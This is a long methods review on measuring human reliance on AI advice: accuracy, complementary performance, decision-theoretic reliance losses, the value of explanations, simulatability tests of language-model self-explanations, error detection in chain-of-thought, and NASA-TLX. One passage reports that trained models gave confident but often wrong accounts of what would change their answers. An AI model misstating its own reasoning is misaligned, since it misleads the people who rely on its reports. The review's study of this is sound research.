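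Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values and recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). A researcher can't label that choice as over-reliance or under-reliance. Park and colleagues instead recorded how much people would let an adviser do. Participants chose none of the three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one about a new task, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, so they are closer to intentions than to reliance.

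The switch fraction and weight of advice would still work for such questions if people answered both before and after seeing the advice, but they would measure only how much the AI influenced the answers. Reliance on AI-written text is also hard to measure because people can accept some parts and not others. Someone might keep two paragraphs of a drafted letter, rewrite a third and delete the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to develop reliance measures for this kind of use.

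## Measuring task performance and the value of an explanation

Task performance is how well people do the job the AI is meant to help with, and researchers usually measure it as accuracy. Unlike RAIR and RSR, accuracy doesn't require participants to give a first answer before they see the AI's advice, so researchers can calculate it in any experiment where they know the correct answers.

Researchers still have to choose what counts as right. If 95 of 100 moles are harmless, a doctor who calls all of them harmless is 95% accurate but misses every melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas that doctors recognised and the share of harmless moles they cleared, so that doctor would score 50%. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, some physicians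 received a list of possible diagnoses from a language model. The main figure for this group counts a case as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top five. Counting only the top diagnosis lowers accuracy to 65%.

### How much explanations add to accuracy

Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles is the largest recent attempt to pool accuracy results. Accuracy with AI and explanations was 0.52 standard deviations higher than with no support (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 people) and 0.09 higher than with AI alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 people). In a study where accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences would be about 8 points and just over 1 point.

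Haag's checks suggest that the second figure is not small because large gains in some studies cancel large losses in others. Without five unusual results, the average was 0.10 and the studies differed little more than chance would produce. Results varied far more in the comparison with no support, even after Haag removed its outliers.

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after the experiment. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The table shows how much explanations added to AI advice for each risk level and for each type of explanation.

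| Studies | Difference from AI alone (SMD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the differences between the three risk groups were significant. (Haag also calls the result for the "some concerns" group significant, although its interval includes zero.) Without the four high-risk studies, the overall advantage of explanations fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. This makes a large average benefit unlikely, though explanations may still have some effect.

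The three explanation types did not differ significantly. Only feature-based explanations had a gain clearly above zero, but the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include the same gain. Haag suggests that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task. For example, a counterfactual might help someone explore how to change an outcome but slow down a quick yes-or-no judgement. The meta-analysis could not test this because the studies did not measure fit.

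All these results concern classification, where people choose from a fixed set of answers. Haag left out numerical estimates and rankings. Haag also left out studies that showed explanations only after a task to help people learn for the next one, so the result provides little evidence about explanations as teaching material. The meta-analysis covered feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations, but not the free text that language models now write.

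Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested free-text explanations on 320 people. Participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o (accessed in March 2025), either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. They followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

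The extremely persuasive texts also slowed people down. Marusich and colleagues started timing only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the actual delay was longer than they measured. They compared the texts with ones from newer models and did not expect very different results, but they have not tested the newer texts on people.

### Complementary performance

People may do better with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Complementary performance means that a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this "synergy" and use "augmentation" for outperforming only the unaided person. Their meta-analysis, which MIT Sloan describes as covering 370 results from 106 experiments, found that combinations did worse on average than the better of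 the two alone. Results were more promising for creating content and for tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what complementary performance requires. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, they beat the AI only when they overrule it correctly more often than incorrectly. They beat their own unaided performance only when the AI's advice corrects more of their answers than it makes wrong.

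This is why the loan officer beat the AI only when she had the explanation. Without it, she overruled the AI correctly 7 times and incorrectly 8 times. With it, she overruled the AI correctly 4 times and incorrectly 3 times.

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies that used a two-step protocol. The last two columns count the cases in which doctors kept their own answer when the AI's answer was different.

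| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Rightly overruled AI | Wrongly overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
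| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors with AI achieved complementary performance in the last three studies, where doctors alone were slightly better than the AI. They did not achieve it in the four studies where the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their counts suggest instead that doctors in the four failures overruled the AI too often. They kept 85–91% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but accepted only 16–41% of its corrections to their wrong ones. Always following the AI would have given better results. Complementary performance also becomes harder to reach as the AI gets more accurate, even if doctors behave exactly as before, because the AI alone is harder to beat.

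The largest gain was in the smallest study, which used spinal X-rays. Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would produce only 84 decisions, but the study's table contains 288, so the sample size is unclear.

The colitis study shows an effect that RAIR and RSR would not capture. In 52 cases, doctors reached the right answer even though their first answer and the AI's were both wrong. In another 15, they ended up wrong after both had been right. The net gain of 37 cases is more than half of the 70 extra cases that doctors got right with AI.

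Researchers can also count how many individuals achieve complementary performance. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, 30% of participants beat the AI when they saw only its prediction, 31% with a neutral explanation and 23–24% with the two persuasive ones. The differences were not significant, and some participants will have beaten the AI by luck. If an AI is right on 14 of 20 cases and someone overrules it on five chosen at random, that person will still beat it about 13% of the time.

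*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured the share of participants who beat the better of the two and the average margin over it. It compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Both measures improved as this separation improved. The margin grew by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Participants benefited from knowing when the AI was likely to be wrong, without being told why it gave its answer.

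The margin by which a person beats the AI is more informative than whether they beat it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so beating the AI by one case in 100 counts the same as beating it by ten. However, the margin does not show how much better the person could have done.

### Judging reliance by what a person could have known

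*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares people's decisions with the best ones they could have made from the information they had, and notes that the usual measures can contradict each other. In one example, a loan officer who sees the AI's advice without an explanation gets fewer cases right than the AI alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. Yet she accepts 65% of its wrong advice and rejects only 10% of its right advice, which suggests that she follows it too much.

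The contradiction arises because, under the usual measures, a decision's score depends on whether the advice proved right. As with the doctor and the scans, following advice that is probably right can be the best decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong, so scoring by outcome treats some sound but unlucky decisions as errors of judgement.

To separate the two, researchers need to know how likely the AI was to be right in each kind of case. Suppose the officer's 30 disagreements with the AI fall into two types that she can recognise from the application. Eighteen applicants have a salary, and the AI is correct for 16 of them. The other 12 are self-employed, and the AI is correct for only four. In all 30 cases, the officer is right whenever the AI is wrong.

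The framework uses this information to define several quantities:

- The reliance level is the switch fraction under another name. The officer's is 50% without the explanation and 77% with it.
- The rational baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following oneself. It is 80 cases right, the AI's own score.
- The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who knows these probabilities and chooses whom to follow in each case. This person would follow the AI on salaried applicants and the officer on self-employed ones, and get 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 right.
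- The appropriate reliance level is the one that achieves the benchmark, here 18 of 30 disagreements, or 60%.

Someone who met the benchmark would still accept wrong advice on two salaried applicants and reject correct advice on four self-employed ones. Their RAIR and RSR would both be 0.80, even though they made the best available decision each time.

The gap of four cases between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing well between the officer and the AI. The framework uses this gap as its unit and divides the officer's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

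To separate them, researchers calculate the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. Without the explanation, the officer follows the AI 15 times. She would do best to follow it only on salaried applicants, where it would be right 13.33 times on average. Her own answers would be right for an average of 0.33 of the other three salaried applicants and for eight of the self-employed. Adding the 60 cases that both got right gives a best possible score of 81.67. With the explanation, she follows the AI 23 times. She would then do best to follow it on all 18 salaried applicants and five self-employed ones, which raises the best possible score to 82.33.

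| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (60% is best) | 50% | 77% |
| Cases right | 79 | 81 |
| Best score at that reliance level | 81.67 | 82.33 |
| Reliance loss | (84 − 81.67) ÷ 4 = 0.58 | (84 − 82.33) ÷ 4 = 0.42 |
| Discrimination loss | (81.67 − 79) ÷ 4 = 0.67 | (82.33 − 81) ÷ 4 = 0.33 |

Both losses shrink, even though the officer goes from following the AI slightly too rarely to following it much too often. Measured by distance from 60%, her reliance gets worse, from 10 points off to 17. But her new mistake does less harm, because she loses an average of only 0.33 of a right answer each time she follows the AI on a self-employed applicant, compared with 0.78 each time she fails to follow it on a salaried one.

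The fall in discrimination loss needs careful interpretation because the officer's d′ did not change. The loss fell partly because someone who accepts more advice has fewer chances to pick the wrong cases. An officer who always followed the AI would have a reliance loss of 1 but a discrimination loss of 0, despite making no distinctions between cases. Researchers should therefore report the two losses together.

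### Three experiments reanalysed

The researchers applied their framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan in 2019, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it would have beaten the average performance in every group. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by also considering the participants' judgements. The experiment could show whether people accepted more good advice, but it was a poor test of complementary performance.

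In that experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to people who saw heat maps, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it could not show which predictions were wrong. The figure may have helped people weigh the AI's prediction against their own doubts about a particular review.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI achieved complementary performance, but explanations did not improve it. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would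 therefore have helped little, but showing people which answers were doubtful might have helped a lot.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The reanalysis found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on it.

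### Three values of an explanation

The 2024 framework is used to evaluate how people use advice. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider the value of the explanation itself. They argue that an explanation is valuable only if it improves a decision, and that researchers should first check how much improvement is possible. They define three values, which the table applies to the loan example. We assume that 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, so approving everyone would be right 60 times. We also assume that the best possible use of the files would lead to 88 correct decisions.

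| Value | What it compares | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The best decisions possible with all the information about each case, and the best possible without it | 88 − 60 = 28 |
| Human-complementary | The best decisions possible with all the information, and the best someone could make knowing only the person's decisions without the explanation | 88 − 79 = 9 |
| Behavioural | The person's actual decisions with the explanation and without it | 81 − 79 = 2 |

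(The second row assumes that someone who knew only the officer's decisions could do no better than copy them.)

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. If it is close to zero, even perfect use of the information in each case would hardly improve decisions, and the researchers should find another task. The human-complementary value measures how much useful information people have not yet used. A small behavioural value is disappointing if the human-complementary value is large, but it is to be expected if people already use nearly all the useful information.

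Guo and colleagues also compare particular explanations by calculating what an ideal decision-maker could learn from the explanation alone, or from the explanation and the person's own decision. These figures measure how much of the missing information an explanation states directly. Any other benefit would have to come from helping people notice something in the case itself.

Such calculations can also guide the design of explanations. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses complementary information as a training goal, so a language model learns to point out textual evidence that decision-makers have not used.

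### What the three values showed in practice

Guo and colleagues first tried their method on a medical decision, whether to order an invasive test after a chest X-ray. The theoretical value was about a quarter of the baseline score, so there was room for explanations to help. None of the four explanation types conveyed much of that value directly, though examples of similar patients conveyed more of it than two methods that scored feature importance. However, Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions by applying rules to radiology reports, so the results show how the method works more than what doctors need.

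They then returned to the hotel reviews used by Lai and Tan. People were poor at spotting fake reviews, and the explanations contained a moderate amount of information that people had missed. Heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples by 8. But heat maps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the intervals for the two kinds of heat map overlap (7 to 13 points for the real ones and 3 to 10 for the random ones).

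Random highlighting cannot help people judge whether the AI is right about a review. It most likely helped by making people follow the AI more, which improved their decisions because the AI was much better than they were. Much of the gain from the real heat maps may have had the same cause. The behavioural value shows that an explanation improved decisions, but researchers need a control such as the random heat map to tell whether its content caused the improvement.

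Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a different part of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. They changed accuracy by only −2 to +1 points, as the method would have predicted. The researchers could have anticipated this by running a small pilot without explanations before the full experiment.

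In the last application, the language model Qwen3-14B simulated auditors who had to tell whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed patterns in the audited model's internal activity. Three patterns contained nearly all the useful information, yet accuracy was still rising at five, when it was 4 points higher than without any. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the auditors did not use all the information in the patterns. Because the auditors were simulated, this "behavioural" value may not hold for people.

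### What the calculations assume

Both frameworks need a payoff for every possible decision and outcome. Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally costly, which few lenders would accept. Suppose a bad loan costs five units and turning away a good customer costs one. Without the explanation, the officer's 21 mistakes might consist of 5 bad loans and 16 lost customers, costing 41 units. With it, her 19 mistakes might consist of 8 bad loans and 11 lost customers, costing 51. The explanation would raise her accuracy but lose the bank money.

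Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for many possible costs when nobody knows the exact ones. If one explanation is more informative whatever the costs, researchers can safely prefer it. Often, though, one explanation will be better for avoiding bad loans and another for avoiding lost customers, so someone has to decide which matters more.

The frameworks also assume that the decision-maker knows the probabilities. In the loan example, a rational officer follows the AI on salaried applicants because she knows that it is right about 16 of 18. A participant who has not learned how the AI performs on each type of applicant cannot reach the benchmark, however well she reasons, so her discrimination loss is partly due to information the researchers did not give her.

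Researchers have to estimate the probabilities from data, which is difficult when every case is different. If they treat each of the 100 applications as its own type, they in effect assume a decision-maker who knows every correct answer in advance. The benchmark then rises from 84 to 90, and discrimination loss is 0.60 both with and without the explanation, so the officer's judgement no longer appears to improve.

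The reanalysis of the three experiments used this generous kind of benchmark for its main results, although a check that grouped similar cases led to the same conclusions. Guo and colleagues note, however, that with grouping the benchmark is a true upper limit only for people who also see the grouped information, and it is hard to show someone a group of X-rays as though it were a single image.

People may also know things that are missing from the data, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient. Guo and colleagues suggest adding people's own decisions to the data. If this improves the best possible predictions, people must have had extra information, and the benchmark should include it.

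Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker who can see both the case and the AI's prediction has the same best possible score with or without an explanation computed only from those two. The explanation gives her no new evidence, because she could have worked it out herself, and it does no harm, because she can ignore it.

Explanations can still help real people, who have limited time and attention. An officer with a 40-page file may overlook an unpaid debt on page 31 until the explanation mentions it. The proof means that any benefit of this kind comes from overcoming a human limit. It does not cover explanations that add information the person cannot see, such as similar past cases from a database she cannot access. The audit may be another exception, since a model's internal activity could contain evidence that is not in its text.

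The ideal decision-maker also reads everything without spending time or money. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies a rational person who has to spend one or the other to find out more, and shows that AI advice can make her final decisions worse. Suppose an officer without AI would spend an hour checking a difficult application and be right 95% of the time. The AI's advice makes her 88% sure straight away, and she decides that 7 more percentage points are not worth an hour. Her accuracy falls, but her choice is sensible given the value of her time.

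A researcher who recorded only the loan officer's decisions might call this over-reliance. *Does AI Help or Harm?* therefore recommends measuring how advice changes both the information people look for and what they decide. In the loan example, the researcher would also record which pages of the file the officer opened and how long she spent on them.

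## Measuring understanding, error detection and mental effort

Random highlighting improved people's decisions about hotel reviews, so better decisions do not show that people understood the AI. Researchers have to measure understanding separately, by asking or testing people.

Most researchers measure understanding by asking participants to rate their own. Mangold and colleagues counted 18 questionnaires about understanding in the papers they reviewed, and researchers had validated only five of them. Such ratings often do not match what people actually understand. Suppose the refused loan applicant reads that her low account balance counted most against her. The sentence is short and clear, so she rates her understanding at 7 out of 7. If she also concludes that a higher income would not have helped, she may have misunderstood the model, but this would not show in her rating.

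Researchers also need to decide what people should understand. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI produces its outputs. A medical student might learn from an AI's heat maps what a melanoma looks like and still not know which melanomas the AI misses.

### Four tests of understanding

There are four main ways to test what people have understood about an AI. With the loan model, which looks only at age, income and account balance, participants might have to:

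- predict whether the model will approve a new applicant
- predict whether a refused applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more in the bank
- describe in their own words how the model decides
- say which of its decisions are wrong, or which applicants it tends to misjudge

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes how to run both prediction tests with people. In the new-case test, participants study 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predict its output for 16 or 32 new ones. They then review the original 16 cases, this time with explanations, and predict the same new cases again. They see no explanations while predicting, so they must rely on something general they have learned about the model.

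In the changed-input test, participants see a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predict the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The researchers chose alterations that changed the output about half the time. If the output rarely changed, participants could score well by repeating the original one.

People make their second predictions after more practice, so both tests need a control group that repeats them without explanations.

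Participants' descriptions of the model take longer to score than their predictions. A researcher can list true statements about the model, such as "a higher balance helps", and have two people independently mark each description against the list. This can reveal mistakes that a prediction score would not show. For example, a participant might believe that the loan model penalises unemployed people, even though it has no data on employment. That participant will still often predict its decisions correctly, because unemployed applicants tend to have low incomes.

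Error detection is the measure closest to what people need to do at work, but it tests more than their understanding of the AI. A dermatologist can recognise a wrong diagnosis from her own knowledge without knowing anything about the AI. Asking her beforehand which kinds of photograph the AI will get wrong is a better test of her mental model of the AI.

### Calculating the gain from an explanation

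People can predict many of a model's outputs by common sense, so their accuracy with an explanation doesn't by itself show how much the explanation helped. Studies usually measure the gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. If people predict 60 of 100 outputs correctly without explanations and 72 with them, the gain is 12 percentage points.

People who already score 90 out of 100 cannot gain 12 points, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gain by the largest gain possible. A rise from 60 to 72 gives (72 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60), or 0.30. A rise from 90 to 93 also gives 0.30, but with so little room for improvement, one or two lucky guesses could change the result a lot.

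An explanation can also inflate the gain by revealing the answer. If participants have to predict a loan decision and its explanation begins "Your balance was too low for approval", they only have to read it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this. The method first checks whether a predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone. It then calculates the gain separately for explanations that leak the output and those that do not, and averages the two gains with equal weight. The table uses invented numbers.

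| Explanations | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the output | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | 35 points |
| Do not leak it | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 86 (86%) | 26 points |

The adjusted gain is (35 − 10) ÷ 2, or 12.5 points, less than half the simple gain. The separate rows are more informative because they show that the explanations made predictions worse whenever people had to work out the answer. A leak makes the test too easy, but it does not make the explanation bad, since a good reason for a refusal will often reveal that it was a refusal. Changed-input tests have less of this problem because the explanation is about the original case.

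### Predicting what a language model will answer

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use changed-input tests to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026) provide the clearest evidence about people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

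The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. A researcher who measured only confidence would have reported a large success.

The volunteers' written reasons help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but did little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. The gain also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions, and ranged from −2 to 6 points across seven methods.

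Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models. Averaged over explanations from three models, the gain was about 15 points for the stronger predictor and 30 for the weaker one, compared with 2 for people. The AI predictors could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, human and AI predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses, so AI predictors were a poor substitute for people in this experiment.

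Most of the recent evidence comes from AI predictors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five AI predictors, some of them also among the 18, predicted what each model would conclude about a similar patient who differed in at most two details. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11–37% of the possible improvement.

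In 5–15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A gain in these tests does not always come from learning about the model. In a second study, Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) asked models questions about short passages and gave their step-by-step reasoning to an AI predictor. Reasoning from a Llama model raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted that model's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict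 any competent model's answers. In a related check, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so some of the gain in their study did come from information about the particular model.

The second study also shows that a readable explanation can be uninformative. Naming the sentence that most influenced an answer raised accuracy by 10–17 points, but the gain was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently.

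Training models to explain themselves better does not reliably make their explanations more helpful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five AI predictors of different strengths. Before training, the explanations did not help the predictors. After training, they helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and these claims were often wrong. The same explanation can therefore score positively or negatively depending on the predictor.

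Prediction is harder to score when the output is free text, since nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had people check whether the things an explanation described as important appeared in the model's output for a new input. For news summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, 81–89% of them did, compared with 51–59% for medical suggestions. The study had no comparison without explanations, so these figures don't show whether explanations improved prediction. Most readers would expect a news summary to mention the main event even without an explanation.

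### Predicting the AI and making good decisions

Even people who can predict an AI's answers may not make better decisions with its help. Evidence for this comes from two online experiments described in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time.

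In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 18 without AI, 19 with only its recommendation and 65 with explanations as well. Everyone who saw explanations got four similar meals in one half of the session and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised in the other. Either type could expose a mistake, for instance by showing that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries.

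| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the fat content** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the two types of explanation, yet people caught far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Ratings were inconsistent between the experiments and did not match how well people caught errors. People trusted and preferred the explanations with similar meals in the first experiment, but in the second they preferred the other type, even though they missed more errors with it. They also rated their understanding about equally for both.

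Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention, because people must study the AI's explanation to predict its decision but can skip it when judging a meal. In a small follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while judging the meals, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. This fits the attention account, since talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, asking participants to describe an AI in their own words could also change how they use it, so researchers should leave such questions until the end.

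Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Overall accuracy on the real decisions did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so the prediction test was misleading only about the six meals, out of 24, where the AI was wrong. The prediction experiment also had no group without explanations, so it could not measure any gain from them. The study shows that a prediction test can miss an important difference, but it does not show that the results of such tests never carry over to real decisions.

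Later work shows that decisions can improve without better predictions. The 236 participants in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's predictions. The others also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. For example, a single-value counterfactual might show that the AI would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area were 90 square metres, while one with a range might give 85 to 95 square metres. The range shows people how far they can generalise, so they don't have to guess from a single value.

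The experiment had three parts:

1. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Those who saw intervals made smaller errors than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the scale the researchers used. The other two groups did not differ significantly from that group.
2. In the next 20 rounds, participants saw only the house's features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. No group was significantly better at either.
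3. In the last 30 rounds, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often, but only when they had all the information about the house. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the groups did not differ significantly.

The researchers describe the first part's result as better understanding of the model. But participants could see the AI's prediction at that point, and someone who copied it would have made fairly small errors without understanding the model. The second part tests understanding more directly, and explanations made no measurable difference there. The intervals probably helped people use individual predictions without giving them a mental model they could apply to new houses.

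The greater reliance on the AI in the third part probably helped, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it cannot show whether people who had seen intervals would also have relied more on a less accurate AI.

### Noticing errors in an AI's reasoning

Language models often explain an answer by writing out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in this reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture and a short description of a situation, with an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or made up a detail.

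Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The last column gives d′, a measure from signal detection theory, calculated from the published rates. A false alarm here means reporting an error when the reasoning was sound.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | d′ |
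|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.51 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

People were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other errors. This is a problem because missing steps were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six AI models. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, though, in which case they had not overlooked anything.

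Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). Reporting an error had weaker, negative correlations with agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that people often equate trust with agreeing with the verdict, whatever the flaws in the reasoning. The strong correlation supports a link between trust and agreement, but "whatever the flaws" goes too far, because trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or a made-up detail. A negative correlation between spotting errors and trust is also desirable. It is more worrying that people who missed an error had an average trust of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

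A confident tone made errors harder to notice without changing trust. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the text used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with cautious wording. Average trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect of the confident tone.

These detection rates may overstate how often people notice errors in ordinary use, because the question about errors told participants to look for them. Participants also answered only yes or no, so someone who objected to a correct step in flawed reasoning counted as having found the error. Asking participants to mark the faulty sentence would fix this for contradictions and made-up details. For a missing step, they would have to say what was missing.

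### Mental effort

The best-known questionnaire on mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, people also go through all 15 pairs of aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times they choose it. The ratings below are invented.

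| Aspect | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 240 | 15 | 805 |
| Score | 240 ÷ 6 = 40 | | 805 ÷ 15 = 54 |

The two scores differ by 14 points for the same person, so researchers need to say which one they used. If an explanation raised mental demand from 70 to 85, the simple score would rise by only 2.5 points and the weighted score by 5. Reading an explanation on a screen involves almost no physical demand, which lowers the simple average. Researchers should therefore report the mental demand rating separately.

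Ratings given at the end of a session also depend on memory. Buçinca and colleagues instead asked one question about mental demand after every four predictions. On a five-point scale, people rated the ingredient lists slightly more demanding than the similar meals (2.94 versus 2.79).

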